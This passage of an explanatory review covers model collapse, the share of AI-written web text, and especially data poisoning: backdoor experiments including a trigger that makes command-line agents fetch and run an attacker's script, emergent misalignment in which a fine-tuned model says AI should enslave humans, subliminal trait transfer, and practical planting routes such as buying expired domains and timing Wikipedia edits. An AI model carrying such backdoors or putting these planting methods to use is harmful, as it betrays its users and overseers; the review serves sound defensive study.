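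Some of the conflict with Fang's result disappears once the kind of shift is specified. Suppose a model trained on source A gets 60 percent accuracy on sketches and 30 percent on unusual positions, and a model trained on source B gets the opposite results. If training on a mixture gives 45 percent on both, the mixture is worse than the best source on each test, but its worst result is 15 points higher than that of either source. A developer who knows which cases the model will face should prefer the matching source, while one who expects an attacker to look for the model's weakness has reason to mix.

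Later work also found uneven effects. Kempf and colleagues added styles one at a time and found that some slightly lowered accuracy on the tested style. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) studied models that drive using camera images. Training under two sets of conditions instead of one raised accuracy in an unfamiliar urban setting from 60.6 to 70.1 percent, but lowered accuracy under the original training conditions from 100 to 98.3 percent. Adding a third set lowered accuracy in another unfamiliar setting from 99.4 to 94.1 percent. The authors attribute such losses to the model having to divide its limited capacity among more kinds of cases.

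### Model collapse

Diversity can also shrink over time when models learn from the output of earlier models. In this process, called model collapse, models first lose rare cases and then become less accurate in general. Suppose a phrase makes up one in 10,000 of the phrases people write, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates 10,000 phrases. The chance that the rare phrase is missing from the output is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37 percent. If it is missing, a second model trained only on that output will seldom or never produce it, and the phrase is even less likely to appear in the third model's training data.

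The same process can be calculated exactly for a normal distribution, the bell curve. Draw 100 values from a curve with variance 1 and fit a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means taking the sample's own mean and its average squared distance from that mean. Draw 100 values from the new curve, fit again, and repeat. A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so each fit underestimates the variance by a factor of 1 − 1/n on average:

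E[σₜ²] = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ · σ₀²

With n = 100, the expected variance shrinks by 1 percent a generation, so after 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, of the original. A few runs that keep much more of their variance raise this average, and in a typical run the variance falls to about 13 percent. The mean also drifts, because each sample mean is slightly off and the next generation starts from it. After 100 generations the typical error in the mean is 0.8 of the original standard deviation, so the last model produces a narrow range of values around the wrong point.

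*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error that accumulate from one generation of models to the next: finite samples, limits on what a model of a given design can represent, and imperfections in the training procedure.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) brought the problem to wide attention. According to the survey in *Context Collapse* (2026), they showed that carelessly training on model output causes irreversible defects, in which rare events vanish and the model's behaviour narrows. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that collapse depends on discarding the old data. If each generation's output is added to the original data instead of replacing them, the error remains bounded.

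The bell curve shows why. In this version, the first 100 real values stay in the pool, and each generation adds 100 values and refits the curve to the whole pool. The tenth batch is only a tenth of the pool, so its random error moves the mean a tenth as much as it would if the curve were fitted to that batch alone. The squared errors therefore add up in proportion to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65. The table compares this with replacement and with an equally large pool of real values only.

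| After 100 generations | Expected variance | Typical error in the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each batch replaces the last | 37% | 0.80 |
| Each batch joins the pool | 98% | 0.13 |
| Pool of 10,000 real values | 99.99% | 0.01 |

The error in the second row stays bounded, unlike in the first, but it is far larger than in the third. After the first few batches, adding more model output barely changes the accuracy of the estimate. Papers disagree on whether this counts as collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses the term when the error is much larger than training on the same amount of natural data would give. The pool has collapsed by that definition, but not by one that requires the error to grow without limit.

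This difference also explains much of the dispute as of 2026. Researchers broadly agree on pure replacement, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* says makes collapse inevitable. A thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), proves a similar result for normal distributions and argues that keeping even 1 percent of real data changes the outcome qualitatively. *Context Collapse* reports a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1 percent of synthetic data can stop further data from improving a model. This proof is compatible with the reply by Gerstgrasser's team, because a model's error can remain bounded and still stop falling.

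Most of this theory also assumes that developers use model output without checking it, as *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) points out. A check adds information from outside the loop. Testing generated code, for instance, can filter out programs that fail. But according to *SynthSentry* (2026), such remedies require control over the training loop, knowledge of the model that generated the data, or reliable labels. A developer who downloads text from the open web often has none of these for a given page.

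### How much of the web is machine-made

The largest estimate comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 of Common Crawl's collections between 2019 and August 2026. Because programs that detect machine-written text make mistakes, the researchers used two and corrected the results for false alarms and misses. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used one detector on English pages from Common Crawl. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) looked only at newly published English pages in the Internet Archive.

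| Study | Pages | Share written or edited by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | 10% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published, mid-2025 | About 35% |

The two estimates for English pages in Common Crawl differ by a factor of three, although both teams used the same detector, Open Pangram. Visokay's team added a second detector for English, corrected for errors and excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. These choices may explain part of the gap, but the true share remains uncertain. Bestvater and colleagues also found signs of AI in over a third of pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. That figure covers only the 10 to 15 percent of pages that carry a publication date, and the Pew Research Center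 notes that these pages are not a random subset.

It is clearer that the share of machine-made text is rising than how large it is. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. Their figures imply a share of about 11 percent in January 2025, just after the last of the crawls used for Olmo 3. Those crawls went back to 2013, so a developer who uses the whole archive is adding machine-made text to older human text, which is closer to accumulation than to replacement.

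None of these surveys trained a model, so they measure exposure to the risk of collapse rather than collapse itself. Dolezal and colleagues did look for a loss of diversity in the text, and found that pairs of AI-written pages were 33 percent more alike in meaning than pairs of other pages, with average similarities of 0.070 and 0.053. Months with more AI text also had more similar pages overall. The researchers found no significant link between the amount of AI text and factual errors or uniformity of style, though with only 33 months of data they could have missed a modest one. They also compared meaning by average similarity between pairs, which is close to the measure that Su and colleagues advise against. They leave open whether collapse occurs when models learn from many different models instead of from their own predecessors.

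### Filtering against coverage

Filtering for quality can reduce diversity, because rare kinds of text are the least likely to resemble the examples that a quality filter such as Olmo 3's favours. An accurate page in a regional dialect could therefore score poorly. A page of raw server logs could too, and it might also fail the earlier rule against too many symbols, even though training on it would help a model that defends networks.

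A modest difference in scores can change the mixture greatly. If 2 percent of pages are in a dialect, and a filter keeps 25 percent of standard pages but only 5 percent of dialect pages, the dialect's share falls to 0.4 percent. If the developers judge the filter by average loss on standard text, the result will look like an improvement.

One of Fang's smaller experiments shows that a filter can do more harm than good. The captions in the set of 464,000 ImageNet images were about 90 percent English. A filter meant to keep only English captions removed 21 percent of the images, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 31.5 to 26.5 percent. When the captions consisted of titles alone, the filter removed 57 percent of the same set, probably because it often failed to recognise English in very short texts. Fang and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to the smaller amount of data, but they did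 not test which kinds of image it affected most.

The spread of AI-generated text worsens the conflict. A developer could avoid much of this text by favoring well-connected websites. In August 2026, Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6 percent of pages from the most central sites, such as large platforms and international institutions, and on 27.5 percent of pages from the least connected sites. But the two least central of their six tiers contained 70.5 percent of all pages. Those tiers included the websites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a German hair salon and an Argentine financial planner. The subjects and ways of writing on such sites may be missing from the central ones.

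Filtering with a detector creates a different imbalance, between languages. Binoculars, one of the detectors Visokay's team tested, caught only 15 percent of machine-written texts in a benchmark of languages other than English, so the team used it only for English. A developer who applied it to every language would remove machine-written text from the English data but leave most of it in the rest. Smaller languages have less human writing, so machine-written text would then make up a larger share of their data.

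Developers can reduce these losses by setting a separate threshold for each language or topic, to keep the best pages in each. This lets in some pages that a single threshold would have rejected, and it protects only the languages and topics that the developers have identified.

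## Data poisoning: how a small amount of planted data changes a model

The faults described so far can arise by accident, but in data poisoning someone plants them on purpose. In one set of experiments, 250 planted documents in a collection of 260 billion tokens were enough to give a model a simple hidden behaviour. Attempts to create more harmful behaviours have needed more planted text or have failed.

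### Degradation, targeted errors and backdoors

In general degradation, an attacker tries to make a model worse at everything. To ruin the network monitor from the earlier examples, the attacker could change labels at random throughout its training records. This would take many changes, because random errors partly average out. It would also be easy to notice, because the monitor's test scores would fall.

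A targeted error changes the model's answers on only one subject. The attacker could deliberately mark improper night transfers as routine backups, as the labeller did by mistake. A test with correctly labelled night transfers would reveal the error.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input. A monitor with a backdoor might catch improper transfers at every hour but ignore any file with a certain unusual string in its name. For the attacker, a backdoor has to meet two conditions:

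P(planted behaviour | input with the trigger) is high

P(planted behaviour | input without the trigger) is close to zero

The second condition makes a backdoor hard to find. If the trigger occurs in one ordinary input in a billion, a test of 10,000 ordinary inputs has about a one in 100,000 chance of including it. Researchers often also measure how a model responds to strings that resemble the trigger, because a backdoor that similar strings can activate is easier to discover by accident.

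### Two identical tutorials

Under the definition in *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), content counts as data poisoning only if it is designed to corrupt a model's training data. Suppose that two websites publish the router guide from the earlier example, including its bad advice about the factory password. If one writer believes the advice, while the other knows it is wrong and wants language models to repeat it, only the second writer's guide is data poisoning.

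The training procedure has no access to the authors' intentions, so at the same point in training, either guide produces the same loss and the same change in the parameters. A pipeline like Olmo 3's would keep only one of the two copies, and might well keep the malicious one.

An honest author may correct a false page after a complaint, and an investigator can infer little about other pages from the mistake. An attacker can choose the subject, publish more pages and change them when a filter removes the first ones, so an investigator who finds one planted page has reason to look for others. Many public warnings use the word "pollution" for both cases. In Science and Technology Daily (2025), a Chinese newspaper, Dong Jiwei of the Tongdun AI research institute attributes polluted data to both deliberate poisoning and careless collection and checking.

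People also use "poisoning" for attacks that change the input to a trained model rather than its training data. Unlike data poisoning, these attacks don't change the model's parameters.

| Fault or attack | What it changes | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental error in training data | The model's parameters | Until further training removes it |
| Data poisoning | The model's parameters | Until further training removes it |
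| Prompt injection | Text that the model reads during a task, which contains hidden instructions | While the model is reading that text |
| Poisoned search results | Pages that the model looks up to answer a question | While the search returns those pages |
| Poisoned memory | Notes that an agent keeps between sessions | Until someone deletes the notes |

In July 2026, The Hacker News' *Data Poisoning* page reported a memory attack in which a single email could make an AI assistant save a false fact about its user, which then influenced its answers in later sessions. *解决AI数据“投毒”问题,刻不容缓* ("Solving AI data 'poisoning' is urgent"), from the Chinese trade publication 数据猿, describes companies that fill the web with promotional articles so that AI search tools recommend their clients. It calls this poisoning too, and its definition covers both training data and the pages that a model looks up.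 An operator can stop the articles from influencing answers based on search by removing them from the search results, but removing them from the web does not change a model already trained on them.

### Why clean data may not dilute a backdoor

Adding clean data weakens most errors, because the clean examples contradict them. Suppose an attacker plants m documents with a wrong answer to a question, and the clean data contain the right answer c times. A model that matches the frequencies in its data will learn the wrong answer with a probability of about

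m / (m + c)

As the clean collection grows, c grows and the probability falls. But if the planted documents link a behaviour to a trigger that appears nowhere else, c stays at zero however much ordinary text the developer adds.

| 250 planted documents | Contrary examples in clean data | Learned probability |
|---|---|---|
| Common question | 1,000 | 20% |
| Common question, 20 times as much clean data | 20,000 | 1.2% |
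| Rare trigger | 0 | 100% |
| Rare trigger, 20 times as much clean data | 0 | 100% |

These figures give the probability that training pushes the model towards, but not how quickly the model reaches it. A single document changes the parameters very little, so an attacker needs more than one. The model also uses the same parameters to process ordinary text, and training on that text can gradually erase what it learned about the trigger. A larger training set gives more opportunity for this to happen, but larger models usually learn more from each example, and only experiments can show which effect is stronger.

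### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published test. Researchers at the AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents that linked a trigger phrase to random text, so that a model with the backdoor would write gibberish when the phrase appeared in its input and behave normally otherwise.

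Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that the Chinchilla scaling law recommends for a given computing budget. The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each of the 24 resulting combinations.

An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50 compared with its output without the trigger. The attack failed at every model size with 100 planted documents but succeeded at every size with 250. By the end of training, the rise exceeded 200 in all the models with 250 or 500 planted documents.

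The planted documents had an average length of 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

For the largest model, the poison rate, meaning the planted share of the training data, was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 percent

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison rate with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% |
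| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

In the charts that Anthropic published with the study, 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model, which has 600 million parameters, and by at least 400 in the larger ones. The smallest model responded least even though the share of poisoned documents in its training data was about 22 times that of the largest model. If that share had determined success, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents to match the smallest.

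Souly and colleagues then tested whether the number of planted examples also mattered for other behaviours. They gave a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. With poison rates from 0.1 to 5 percent, the backdoor's success still depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen. Packing many of them into the same batch made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the association.

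The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. This backdoor was more serious, because the trigger made an 8-billion-parameter model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how often the attack succeeded.

The backdoor in the main experiment only made the model produce gibberish, which is harmless and which users would notice at once. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without any post-training, and they did not test whether the backdoor would survive the post-training that a commercial assistant receives. In the language-switching experiment, at least 1,700 further training steps on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed the planted examples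 into the data.

Souly's models were also trained on far fewer tokens per parameter than is now common, between 10 and 40, compared with about 850 for the smaller Olmo 3 model. Larger models may offset the extra clean data because they can learn from fewer examples. If so, the same number of poisoned examples might no longer be enough when the data grow and the model does not. The runs with half and double the data are evidence against this, but they cover only a fourfold range.

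Anthropic also argues that attackers were already limited mainly by access to the training data, and less by the exact number of documents they could insert. On this view, the finding removes the lesser obstacle, but attackers still have to gain access to the data.

### What survives post-training

A backdoor in a pretrained model is of little use to an attacker if post-training removes it. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of attack on models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They pretrained each model on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them planted, and then post-trained it as a chatbot on clean example answers and preference pairs (a better and a worse answer).

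| Intended behaviour | Trigger needed | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Write gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeat confidential text from the prompt | Yes | Measurable, and stronger in larger models |
| Prefer one product, or repeat a false comparison | No | Measurable |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable rise in unsafe answers |

The last attack failed before safety training could remove it. The models had not learned from the planted examples to answer harmful requests coherently, and they often produced repetitive text when the trigger appeared. Souly's team did get coherent answers to harmful requests, but from a finished model that could already hold a conversation. The amount of planted data an attack needs therefore depends partly on the skills the model already has.

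Gibberish output persisted when planted text made up 0.001 percent of the training data, or one million tokens. Zhang and colleagues reported their results as rates, but they gave every model the same amount of text, so their experiment could not show whether an attack needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of tokens. Their result is compatible with Souly's, where the threshold was between 168,000 and 420,000 planted tokens.

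Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous behaviour. They built agents that operate a computer through its command line, the text interface that administrators use. The backdoor made an agent run a command that would download and execute a script from an address the attacker controls. The attacker could change that script at any time without changing the model again.

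The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They planted documents only in the pretraining data. They then post-trained the models on clean data, using a plan adapted from Olmo 3 and ending with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that does not occur in ordinary text, so an attacker would have to place it where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. Such a path can appear in a user's own request, so the attacker does not have to do anything more once the agent is in use.

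| Parameters | Success with an ordinary file path | Success with a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These are results at a poison rate of 0.1 percent, after all post-training. They give the share of about 1,000 test prompts on which the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because an agent in use may meet a trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. It produces much higher numbers than a single attempt would. If each attempt had the same chance p of success,

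success over 32 attempts = 1 − (1 − p)³²

and 92.7 percent would correspond to a p of about 7.9 percent. For the rare string, 10.5 percent would correspond to about 0.35 percent. The true averages are higher if some prompts are more vulnerable than others.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for a clean model. On a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger, they never issued the malicious command.

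The attack's success depended heavily on the form of the planted text. Documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact led to 92.7 percent success with the file path, while documents that showed it in a conversation led to 3.2 percent. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training easily replaces a learned pattern of reply but does not correct a false belief. A developer who searches the data for text that looks like chatbot conversations would therefore miss the more effective kind.

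At 0.1 percent, however, the attacker has to plant about 500,000 documents. The researchers also tried lower rates with the rare string and the largest model. Success over 32 attempts fell to 1.4 percent of prompts with 2,500 documents and 0.8 percent with 50,000. They trained only one model at each lower rate and attribute the higher success with fewer documents to chance. The single 0.1 percent run they used for comparison reached 20.0 percent, almost twice the average of three runs at that rate.

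Hu's 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than Souly's 250 documents. That amount reliably made Souly's models produce gibberish before post-training, but it made Hu's agents produce a specific command on only a small fraction of prompts after post-training. The 250-document figure therefore does not apply to every behaviour.

### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

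Hu's results suggest that poisoning becomes more dangerous as models grow. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found almost the opposite for planted preferences. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that contained short arguments for one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. The planted arguments used no trigger. They then tested whether each model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted company or to an otherwise identical sentence favouring its rival.

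The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, a poisoned model preferred the promoted company than a clean model of the same size did. The poison rate was 0.1 percent.

| Parameters | After pretraining | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Clean post-training left about 40 percent of the shift in the smallest model and less than 15 percent in the two largest. The results are less clear at the lowest poisoning rate, 0.001 percent. Post-training again removed a greater proportion of the shift from the largest model than from the smallest, but it left 2.3 points in the largest and 1.8 in the smallest. Each score comes from 20 test comparisons for each of three pairs of companies, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance.

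The results from before post-training fit the idea that the number of planted tokens matters more than their share of the training data. Graf's larger models trained on proportionally more text, so at a fixed poisoning rate they also received more planted text. Comparing models that received similar amounts of planted text separates the effect of number from the effect of share.

| Model and poison rate | Planted tokens | Shift after pretraining |
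|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters, 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million parameters, 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million parameters, 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million parameters, 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

Within each pair, the larger model saw about ten times as much clean text, but this had little effect on the shift. This is surprising for an attack without a trigger, since ordinary web pages discuss car makers. Perhaps few of those pages compare the two companies as directly as the planted text did, so the clean data contained little contrary evidence here too.

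The disagreement therefore concerns what happens in post-training, and the two experiments differ in nearly every respect that could matter.

| | Hu and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | Run a command when a trigger appears | Prefer one company, with no trigger |
| Parameters | 0.6 to 4 billion | 65 million to 1.3 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 100 billion at every size | 2.6 to 52 billion, growing with size |
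| Planted tokens at 0.1% | 100 million at every size | 2.6 to 52 million, growing with size |
| Clean post-training | Example answers, preference pairs and reinforcement learning | Example answers only |
| Measure of success | At least one malicious command in 32 attempts | The more probable of two sentences |

The amount of planted text cannot explain the conflict by itself, because Graf's larger models received more of it than the smaller ones and still lost more of its effect. Weaker post-training in Hu's study does not explain the conflict either, since Hu's post-training had more stages than Graf's.

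The planted behaviour is a more plausible explanation. Post-training for a chatbot consists largely of answering ordinary questions, and a question comparing cars is an ordinary question. Post-training therefore gives a model many chances to change how it makes such comparisons, and a larger model may learn more from them. None of Hu's post-training examples contained the rare string, so nothing in them directly contradicted the planted rule. The behaviour Hu planted also required the model to produce an exact command while working on another task, which a small model may do badly even if it has learned the association. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that larger models were more vulnerable to the attack that copied confidential text, which requires some skill, but they found no clear effect of size for the other attacks, including planted preferences.

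Neither Hu's nor Graf's team varied these factors one at a time, so the explanation remains untested. The evidence so far does not show that larger models are generally safer or more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as great in leading commercial models, but the largest model they trained had 4 billion parameters.

### The figure from China's Ministry of State Security

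One of the most widely repeated statistics on data poisoning comes from an article that China's Ministry of State Security published on 5 August 2025. The ministry cited research showing that harmful outputs can increase by 11.2 percent when false text makes up 0.01 percent of the training data, according to *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025) in China Daily. Science and Technology Daily gave the same figure and added that 0.001 percent false text raises harmful outputs by 7.2 percent. Neither newspaper named the research.

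The likely source is *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a study by Alber and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the researchers report that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 percent, with false claims about vaccines increased harmful content by 4.8 percent. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the same increase. Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, which reposts a press account of the study, reports that over 7 percent of answers were harmful at that replacement rate.

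The 7.2 percent in the Chinese report therefore looks like the total share of harmful answers, misread as an increase. The 11.2 percent for ten times as much false text may also come from this study, but that is unconfirmed. Even if it does, it covers only false medical claims in answers to medical prompts, so it does not support an estimate of how much false text increases harmful output in general.

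The attack by Alber and colleagues used 2,000 generated articles that cost five dollars, and the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks. They also estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters and two trillion training tokens, would need 40,000 articles. They assumed that the planted text must grow in proportion to the training data. The number might be smaller if Souly's finding applies here. But vaccines are a common subject, and a larger collection contains more accurate pages about them, so the proportional estimate could be closer to the truth for this kind of attack.

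### When the examples do not reveal the harm

All the attacks above use planted text that states or demonstrates at least part of the unwanted behaviour. Two findings from 2025 cast more doubt on the idea that a developer can judge data by reading it.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples. In each, a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of eight questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. This spread from a narrow fault to much broader misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment.

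A control experiment used similarly flawed code, but the users asked for insecure examples to use in a security class. The broad misbehaviour almost disappeared. The effect therefore depended not only on the code but also on what the exchange implied about the assistant's conduct. A reviewer who checked only whether the code was secure would give both datasets the same rating. In another experiment, the researchers made the misbehaviour depend on a trigger, so the model appeared normal without it.

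*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) later reported emergent misalignment in models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. The effect appeared in several model families, including in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, and some models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time. Emergent misalignment is therefore not limited to code or to GPT-4o. But the fine-tuning datasets consisted entirely of bad examples, so these experiments do not show that a few such examples in a large, mixed dataset would have the same effect.

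An expert could find a flaw in each example in Betley's experiment, but in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues trained models on data with no visible connection to the behaviour the models acquired. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a student model on the remaining sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards.

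Harmful traits passed between models in the same way. A student model trained on number sequences from a teacher fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers nearly 10 percent of the time, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

The effect generally required a teacher and student that started from the same parameters, and a short calculation explains why. Let the student have parameters θ₀ and the teacher θ₀ + δ, where δ is a small change that includes the unwanted trait. For an input x, the teacher's output differs from the student's by approximately J(x)δ, where J(x) is a table of how strongly each output responds to each parameter. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move in the direction

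E[J(x)ᵀJ(x)] δ

where E is the average over the training inputs. Multiplying this direction by δ shows how far the step carries the student towards the teacher:

δᵀ E[J(x)ᵀJ(x)] δ = E‖J(x)δ‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. By learning to copy the teacher's numbers, the student can therefore also acquire other parts of δ. If the student started from different parameters, the same change δ would have a different effect on it, and the argument would no longer apply.

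This condition narrows the risk considerably. The QwQ text in Olmo 3's training data, for instance, came from a model that started from different parameters. The danger is greater for a company that uses one of its own models to generate training data for a closely related one. Filtering that data for offensive or incorrect content would not rule out a hidden trait, but the company could at least identify the risk by recording which model produced the data.

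Later work suggests that the transfer is fragile. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) reproduced it in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* and traced it largely to a small number of tokens where teachers with different traits would have chosen differently. Excluding those tokens from training mostly removed the effect. Paraphrasing the prompts was also usually enough to suppress it.

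## How planted content reaches training data

An outsider can plant text in a language model's training data by publishing it on the web, but only if a crawler saves it and the developer's filters don't remove it. Simulations suggest that a determined attacker could get text through all of these steps. A network of pro-Russian websites has already put tens of thousands of pages into Common Crawl's archive, but it is not known whether any commercial model learned from them.

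The poisoning experiments described so far skipped these steps, because the researchers added the planted documents to the training data themselves. For an attacker on the web, the chance that a planted text ends up in the data is

P(inclusion) = P(published) × P(captured | published) × P(kept | captured)

where the vertical bar means "given that it was". If the product is one in 1,000, an attacker who needs 250 documents in the data must try about 250,000 times.

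### Web addresses that change hands

Many image collections for training are lists of web addresses with captions, because storing billions of pictures is expensive and raises copyright and privacy problems. Developers download the pictures from these addresses, sometimes years after the list was compiled, and by then an address may lead to a different picture. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described how an attacker could exploit this delay. They called the method split-view poisoning, because the people who compile the list and the people who use it see different content.

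The attacker only has to buy expired domain names. For less than $60 a year, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled at least 0.01 percent of the images in each collection they examined. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 of roughly 408 million images. Control of 0.1 percent of COYO-700M would have cost $1,000 even on the day it was released in August 2022, because some domains had already expired during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting addresses.

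The researchers bought six expired domain names from each collection and recorded who requested the missing images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 percent of the total. They could not change the captions, so they replaced images whose captions already contained the wrong answer they wanted. When they trained an image model similar to CLIP on this copy, the attack made it misclassify a chosen picture 60 percent of the time.

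A list can prevent this attack by including a hash of every image, so that a download program can discard any image that has changed. By the 2024 version of the paper, the makers of six lists had added hashes, and Carlini's team had added a checking option to the most popular download program. Three lists that came out after the paper first appeared had no hashes. Checking also discards many harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress them. Of the 3.3 million images in a list from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly.

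### Edits timed for a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but its editors undo about half of all vandalism within five minutes. Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site, so developers usually train on snapshots, the complete copies it offers twice a month. A false sentence that is on a page when the page is copied stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it a minute later.

The copying program goes through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed. Carlini and colleagues could therefore predict when it would reach most articles to within about 30 minutes. A planted edit succeeds if it arrives before the copy and no editor undoes it in between:

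share of edits that succeed = average over articles of (1 if the edit is in time, otherwise 0) × (1 − chance that an editor undoes it first)

Editors have more time to notice a malicious edit if it is made early, but a late edit may miss the snapshot. The researchers made no edits themselves and worked from 18 months of Wikipedia's editing history. They estimated that, with the best timing, 6.5 percent of malicious edits to English articles would succeed. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, and most were higher than for English. The researchers consider 6.5 percent a conservative estimate for a single edit, but limits on editing and blocked accounts would probably stop anyone from poisoning that share of the encyclopaedia.

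The paper recommended copying Wikipedia articles in a random order, or holding each snapshot for a day so that trusted editors could still correct it. A one-day delay would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from about 50 to 90 percent. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia supplies 0.067 percent of the documents in the collection used to train Olmo 3, so Graf and colleagues looked for a way to plant content elsewhere on the web. They chose comment sections, where a program can add text to other people's pages. They searched 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive for comments and replaced those they found with short arguments. Then they ran the altered pages through the tools that prepared Olmo 3's data.

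| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page carries comments | 3.4% |
| The planted comment is still there after text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes the simple rules | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

The last three rows multiply to about 5.5 percent, and the chance of inclusion is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

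At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 planted documents in the final data would need about 250/0.0013, or 190,000, attempts.

Most of these attempts would fail immediately, because 97 percent of the sampled pages have no comments. An attacker who targeted only pages with comments would have to post about 250/(0.719 × 0.055), or 6,300 times. But in a larger count by Graf's team, only about 23 percent of pages with comments let visitors post without an account. If those pages survive filtering as often as the others, the attacker would have to search about 28,000 pages with comments to find enough that allow this.

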